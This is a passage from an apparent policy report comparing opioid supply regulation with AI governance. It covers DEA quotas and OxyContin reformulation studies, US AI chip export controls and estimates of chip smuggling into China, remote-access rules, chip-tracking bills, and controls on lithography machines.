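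The drug industry's clearest influence was on Congress, which can weaken a regulator whether or not the regulator's staff are loyal. *The Washington Post* reported that the industry had lobbied for the 2016 law and that drug companies had hired dozens of DEA officials. The DEA itself helped negotiate the law's final wording and did not recommend a veto. This history looks like regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, but neither official inquiry found that staff had let shipments through as a favour to the companies. Caution after the Cardinal case, internal feuds and poor management explain much of the failure without capture.

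Penalties were small while the trade was growing. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, when its annual revenue was about $100 billion. The payment equaled little more than an hour's revenue, although distributors keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. In 2022 the three large distributors completed a settlement with states and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. Opioid settlements across the industry now exceed $50 billion. Settlements that large may deter other companies, but these came more than a decade after the Kermit shipments.

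### After OxyContin became harder to crush

The lawful supply eventually shrank. Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) reports that opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019, while the DEA was cutting quotas. A licensing system can reduce what licensed companies sell. The best evidence on what dependent users do next comes from a change to the pill itself.

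In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The share of Americans who reported misusing the drug had fallen about 40 percent by 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after more than a decade of little change.

Since the new pill reached every state at once, Alpert and colleagues compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, expecting the change to matter most where misuse was highest. Heroin deaths had followed nearly identical trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states before 2010, then rose faster in the high-misuse states from 2011. Each percentage-point reduction in OxyContin misuse was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. They estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found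 no effect on total overdose deaths, because the increase in heroin deaths largely offset the lives saved.

The 80 percent figure is less certain than the comparison between states. The researchers calculated it by applying a relationship they observed across states to the whole country, where heroin use also rose for other reasons.

Evans and colleagues used a statistical method to find when trends in monthly data most likely changed, without specifying in advance when Purdue had switched pills. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a similar downturn that quarter, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause. Heroin deaths also rose most in states that already had both a large heroin market and heavy oxycodone use. They conclude that for each opioid death the new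 pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

Other researchers give the new OxyContin a smaller role. Compton and colleagues pointed out in a 2016 review that heroin use was rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but reply that this does not explain the sudden acceleration in 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, suggests that the fall in shipments of prescription opioids overall mattered more there than the new OxyContin. This is plausible because hydrocodone was so common in the state. On this account, a different restriction was mainly responsible, but people still moved to illegal opioids after the lawful supply tightened.

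The longer-term evidence is worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, argue that the reformulation helped illegal drug markets grow and evolve, so its effects went beyond a temporary switch to heroin. However, Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association that a pill that is harder to abuse may stop some people from ever starting. Death rates among existing users would not reflect most of that benefit.

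### Hydrocodone moves to Schedule II

In October 2014 the DEA moved hydrocodone combination pills from Schedule III to Schedule II, which ended refills. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found that among older patients with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55 to nearly 40 percent, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 percent. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* also found a large immediate drop, but hydrocodone use was already falling and the switch to other opioids was short-lived. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no significant immediate change among lung cancer patients near the end of life. Their doctors perhaps had the strongest reasons to keep prescribing.

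These studies cover patients who could ask a doctor for an alternative. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces* (Martin, Cunliffe, Décary-Hétu and colleagues, 2018) looked for buyers without that option, using software to collect listings and customer reviews from hidden online drug markets before and after the change. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales by American sellers on these markets, compared with the 6.7 percent expected from the earlier trend. Sales of prescription sedatives and stimulants did not change significantly, nor did sales of prescription opioids by sellers outside the United States. Fentanyl went from the least purchased prescription opioid to the second most.

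The comparisons make the rule a likely cause, but these markets handled only a small part of the drug trade. The figures are also shares of sales, so they do not measure how many people who lost hydrocodone prescriptions began buying online.

Together with the OxyContin studies, this evidence fits Caulkins and Reuter's suspicion that enforcement works best early. Tightening supply in 2002 would have left fewer people to switch to heroin, because fewer would have been dependent.

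### What an AI training licence would need

Some proposals would require a licence to train the most powerful AI models. Enforcing this would be easier than the DEA's job in one respect, because very few companies can afford the largest training runs. A regulator could station inspectors at each of them, whereas it could not properly vet 1.7 million doctors, pharmacists and companies. But the opioid case suggests that being able to see what companies are doing achieves little by itself. The pills still reached Kermit even though three distributors handled most of the country's supply and reported their sales to the government.

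An AI regulator would need the power to refuse companies' requests on grounds other than demand. The DEA treated rising opioid sales as a sign of medical need. An AI regulator that based its limits on what companies planned to build would make the same mistake, and would probably raise the limits every year. It would also need enough staff to check companies' reports as they arrived, since a developer could finish a model before anyone had analysed last year's data.

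Suspension would have to be much faster for AI. The head of the DEA took ten months on average to make a final decision, about as long as 10,000 H100s would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. The legal test matters as much as the speed, because under a rule like the 2016 law, officials would have to show an immediate threat from a model that was still in training and had not yet harmed anyone. A lower standard would raise the risk of a mistaken order, so companies would need a quick appeal to a court, but the suspension should stay in force while the court decides.

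Regulators can use all these powers most easily before many people depend on the product. The DEA hesitated to cut quotas partly because patients needed painkillers. If hospitals, businesses and government departments relied on a company's models, a regulator would have a similar reason to hesitate, and the company would have many customers to help it lobby for a weaker law.

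## AI chips: US export controls and the smuggling market in China

Every large training run needs advanced chips, and the United States already restricts who may buy them. These export controls are the closest AI equivalent to controls on the chemicals used to make drugs. Unlike a training ban, they aim to hold back China, and companies in most other countries can still buy the chips. But they have been in force for four years against a determined and well-funded buyer, and researchers have tried to measure how many chips still reach China.

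### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export chips above certain performance levels to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. Chemists similarly alter molecules to escape drug schedules, though Nvidia acted openly and lawfully. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

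In April 2025 the US government halted H20 sales by requiring a licence for them too. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In the meantime, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that over half were B200s, which are part of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Some Chinese buyers seem to have switched to a stronger illegal product when H20 sales stopped, much as some OxyContin users moved to heroin when their pills became harder to abuse.

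President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported no sales by late February. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales were slow even though Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

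Much of the delay came from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese rules that made each company keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep depending on Nvidia. Both governments have restricted the lawful trade, for opposite reasons, a situation with no real equivalent in drug control. American controls are therefore only part of the reason lawful Nvidia chips are scarce in China.

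The government also abandoned a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some model weights. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme and formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

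### Counting the smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips left the lawful trade (diversion) and how many were on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

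The diversion estimate starts with a dozen cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing capacity of 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases, concerning the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of that capacity.

Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists discover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, about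 600,000. Epoch AI's own calculation repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random from its range, and gives a median of 530,000.

The detection rate has by far the largest effect. At 10 percent, the same arithmetic gives about 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it gives about 190,000. These are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the diversion estimate, so most of the uncertainty comes from this one assumption. (Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.)

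Epoch AI based its median detection rate of 25 percent partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. This seems reasonable, because a drug seizure may reveal only one shipment, whereas a chip smuggler has to deceive suppliers with orders, company records and statements about who will use the chips. Investigators who catch him can use those papers to reconstruct his earlier sales. But nobody has measured the rate for chips. Detection also includes discovering a shipment long after it arrived, so a rate of 25 percent does not mean that the authorities stop a quarter of the chips.

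The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so reporters could find sellers fairly easily. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes between 20 and 200 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban, when one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. It then adds chips that buyers import without a broker, which it assumes are about 18 percent of the total.

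| Estimate of smuggling to the end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Two earlier estimates added together | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight, but the combined median is closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, which pull up the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Several cases appear in both estimates, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

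The earlier estimates offer only limited confirmation of Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the figure for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI based much of its resale method on the CNAS model, so all three could be wrong in the same way about how many chips a typical seller handles. They do agree that smuggling grew quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to more powerful chips.

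### Front companies and missing servers

In most of the American cases, the alleged method is simple. A company outside China orders servers and states that it will use them itself. The supplier checks the paperwork and ships the servers, and the company or its brokers send them on to China. Opioid pills reached the pharmacy in Kermit in much the same way, through a recorded sale to a buyer whose papers were in order.

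In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro over a scheme to sell $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a front company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, and most of them went to China through brokers. The three also allegedly set up warehouses full of fake products to fool the authorities, according to *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

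The $2.5 billion is the value of the alleged sales to the front company. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one defendant, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is more indirect. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage, or in buildings that Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under American export law "extremely seriously".

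ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the official account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the case, which is now criminal. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The DEA also knowingly left suspect pharmacies open, but its enforcement did not put a trade truce at risk.

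Proven cases are much smaller. In the Hao Global case, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China, which is less than 1 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In Florida, prosecutors told a court that a sham property company had sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China, and that officers had stopped two further attempts. Suppliers' own checks have sometimes prevented sales. Prosecutors allege that three people used fake buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks blocked the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

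C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for evidence of smuggling. In six months of Chinese government records, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, through little-known suppliers and as part of much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These amounts are far smaller than the billions of dollars in the two large cases. They are good evidence that small routes exist and that Chinese institutions make little effort to hide their purchases, but they are little help in estimating the total amount smuggled.

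### Mark-ups and the enforcement budget

Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, while cocaine sells in rich countries for 50 to 100 times its price in the country of origin. If a mark-up is mainly payment for risk, as Reuter and Kleiman argued, chip smugglers must have thought their risk was fairly low. Competition between sellers may also have kept the mark-up down. Smuggling chips is still very profitable because they are so expensive. In one deal in Epoch AI's list, a broker resold $180 million worth of servers for $230 million.

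Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that smuggling is therefore "a recipe for failure". A large cluster needs regular maintenance, but the growth in smuggling suggests that buyers have found ways to manage without Nvidia's support.

Burnham puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Congress has since added $44 million. The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, which would double the number of people working on export controls. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026, but more than half of that came from a single case about chipmaking equipment, so the total is a poor measure of the risk a chip smuggler runs.

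### Renting chips outside China

Until recently, a Chinese company could use banned chips without breaking American rules, as long as the chips stayed outside China. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese developers could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Epoch AI does not include that capacity in its estimate.

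Chinese AI developers may well have gained more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, those models are not evidence that chips were smuggled into the country.

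A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing provided to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Data centres that already serve these customers at that scale have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule closes the gap between remote access and physical shipments.

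The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations on that many chips would take more than ten years. A company could try to rent just under the limit from several providers, as groups of buyers did with cold medicine. The rule adds together the performance of data centres that are linked and work as one, which should make this harder. Splitting a training run between unconnected data centres would also slow it down considerably, whereas a methamphetamine cook can easily combine medicine from many packets.

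The same rule requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The government says these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $44 billion would buy about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Some of those sales would have gone to customers with no connection to China, so the figure only roughly indicates how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

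### Location checks, customer checks and inspectors

Three bills would go further. As of early December 2026, none was law, but all three were likely to become part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his approval was the last they needed.

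The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track chips after they leave the United States. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. A separate bill on remote access has passed the House of Representatives.

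The Chip Security Act offers several methods of tracking, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. For example, a trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone had extracted the secret code that identifies it. If a smuggler kept the chip offline, officials would know that it had stopped replying but not where it was.

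The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, recalls company representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But on 30 November the company announced that smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking is practical.

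The bill may also be too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could choose "periodic" audits, which need not be a surprise. The Supermicro allegations support this criticism, since anyone who knows when inspectors are coming has time to fill a warehouse with fake servers. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers only chips exported after that, so it would not help find chips already in China.

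Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay where they are supposed to be. Preventing that depends on data centres checking who their customers are. The November rule now encourages these checks, since a centre that cannot rule out Chinese customers may find it hard to buy more chips. A registered address is easy to check, but finding out who ultimately owns the company is harder. C4ADS tried to establish who owns Megaspeed, and could conclude only that some of the owners may have ties to China. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were lawful, so companies may challenge parts of the rule.

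More inspectors would help with all of these measures, and hardly anyone objects to hiring them. C4ADS wants regular checks on buyers after a sale and closer cooperation with governments in Southeast Asia. Burnham would also require American sellers to investigate customers before goods reach the border, because export law does little to stop smugglers from buying chips inside the United States.

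Nvidia has mainly objected to the controls as a whole. Jensen Huang, who led the company until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", because Chinese chipmakers would take it over. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chinese government condemns the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

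### Do the controls work?

Critics of the controls can point out that China apparently got about a third of its AI computing capacity from smugglers despite an export ban, or more than half at the top of Epoch AI's range. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling also tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the controls were not becoming more effective.

The same figures also support a more favourable view. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's capacity and a third of China's, then China has about 2 million of the world's 22 million, or 9 percent. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy, and China paid heavily for part of it. Chinese developers would almost certainly have bought more and better chips if they could have ordered them from Nvidia at the normal price. It is impossible to say how many more, because Beijing's own import restrictions would have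 blocked some of those orders.

The favourable view is probably right if the controls are judged by their purpose, which is to slow China down. They work much like the tax that Caulkins and Reuter describe, raising the price and reducing the quantity without ending the trade. A rule meant to prevent any unlicensed training run would need to be far more effective. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 66 times the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example of a training run, although no single buyer has them all.

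Efforts to control methamphetamine give some reason to think chip enforcement could improve. Closing large suppliers worked better than limiting retail sales, and most of the known chip diversion allegedly went through two companies. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may already have reduced the flow. But chips, unlike ephedrine, can be reused, so closing a smuggling route would not remove those already in China.

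## Chipmaking machines: control at the stage with the fewest suppliers

Nvidia sells AI chips by the million, so smugglers have many chances to divert them. One company makes all of the most advanced machines for producing those chips, and it ships fewer than fifty a year. The United States and its allies have kept those machines out of China since 2019 and added weaker controls on older machines and on memory chips.

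### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines add or etch away material to match. TSMC then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The finished chip combines one or more dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies supply Nvidia's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

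The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a laser in each machine hits molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating plasma that gives off the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it. Each machine costs about $250 million.

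Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Manufacturers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, immersion DUV can print 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure. It can also reach 7 nanometres if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times, but more chips fail. Immersion DUV is China's main substitute for EUV.

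### Has an EUV machine reached China?

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied ever shipping such a machine there, or any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). American officials declined to give evidence, saying the information was sensitive.

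ASML has an interest in denying the claim, but the practical obstacles support its denial. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. ASML shipped only 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, so the company should notice if one disappeared. The ban on complete machines has held for seven years, as far as the public evidence shows, whereas most methamphetamine controls lost their effect within two.

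Parts and expertise have been harder to contain. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, with the help of former ASML engineers working under false names. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it was unaware of this.

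At the time of the report, the prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project's main difficulty was obtaining optics as good as those from Zeiss. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

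### Older machines sold in large numbers

The controls on DUV machines came later and left more gaps. The Dutch government required licences for the better immersion models from September 2023, and later that year partly revoked a licence that ASML already held. One older model, the NXT:1980i, remained available to most Chinese buyers, although it too can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newly restricted models fell to zero, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP.

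| China's share of ASML machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (older still) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, the first full year of the tighter Dutch rules, about 90 of them to China. This resembles the switch American methamphetamine producers made in 1989 from controlled ephedrine powder to uncontrolled tablets. Sales to China have since slowed. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026, though part of the decline reflects the boom in AI orders from other countries.

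Many of the American rules apply only to listed companies, so suppliers could lawfully sell to others. The committee found that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, sold about $900 million less to listed Chinese companies in 2024 than in 2023, but about $2 billion more to companies that seemed to be taking over their role. The United States did not list some of those companies until December 2024. Listing a company did not always stop sales to it. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and its affiliates. The US government approved 110 and denied 22. Most of the approvals were probably for less advanced equipment.

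Differences between allied countries' rules created another gap. From 2022 to 2024, the three large American toolmakers cut their sales to companies already under US restrictions by 56 percent. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which didn't have to follow most of the American rules, more than tripled theirs, to about $4.2 billion. ASML also repairs machines in China and has a service centre in Beijing. The committee does not allege that any of these sales or services broke the law.

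### What China can make

SMIC owns DUV machines but has not matched TSMC. One reason, illustrated by Epoch AI, is that larger dies are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same density of defects, the share of 800-square-millimetre AI dies that work is 0.7 to the power 5.8 (the ratio of the areas), or about 12 percent. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that SMIC's best process could make good phone chips but would have low yields on big AI chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, now uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, for which the same calculation gives a yield of 35 percent.

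Huawei had earlier avoided this problem by getting dies from TSMC through a shell company. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* puts Huawei's stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for about 1.4 million Ascend 910C chips. TSMC, like the distributors that supplied opioid pills to Kermit, evidently did not know enough about its customer.

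Memory now limits Huawei's chip production more than factory capacity does. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough factory capacity for Huawei's chips by the end of that year. The US did not restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last few months before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and its estimate of Huawei's production that year shows that the company still depends on foreign memory.

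| Huawei chip | Memory | Estimated production, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips with the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing capacity, so the national total is probably about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the capacity of an H100. On these figures, chips with foreign HBM provide about 385,000 H100-equivalents, or 44 percent of Huawei's total.

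Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it is inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The comparison with Nvidia doesn't depend much on that estimate. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could still be around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, partly because Nvidia's chips are also improving. So the controls have severely limited how many AI chips China can make. China bought plenty of the older lithography machines, but the HBM controls made up for some of this weakness in the DUV controls.

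### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that tighter American controls would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a motive to oppose the controls because it stands to lose sales, but the argument is plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production line on an untested local machine. If it can't buy from ASML, the local toolmaker gains a customer and can learn from the faults that customer finds.

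Huawei lost access to American suppliers in 2019, and now funds Chinese toolmakers and helps get their machines into factories. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei and SMIC are testing an immersion DUV machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. In July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had begun making immersion machines. The plan is to build five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Euronext, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025.

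Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own machines anyway. Long before the broad controls, its 2015 industrial plan set targets of making immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The congressional committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

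Both sides are probably partly right. Controls give China a stronger reason to replace foreign machines but deny it the parts and service that would make this easier. For EUV, the second effect has almost certainly been larger. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, and it relies on about 5,100 suppliers. China should need less time because it knows the technology works and can study ASML's parts, but extra money can't quickly replace thousands of specialised suppliers. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to predict commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. This may be consistent with the 2030 date for the prototype, because making a few working chips is much easier than running a reliable production line.

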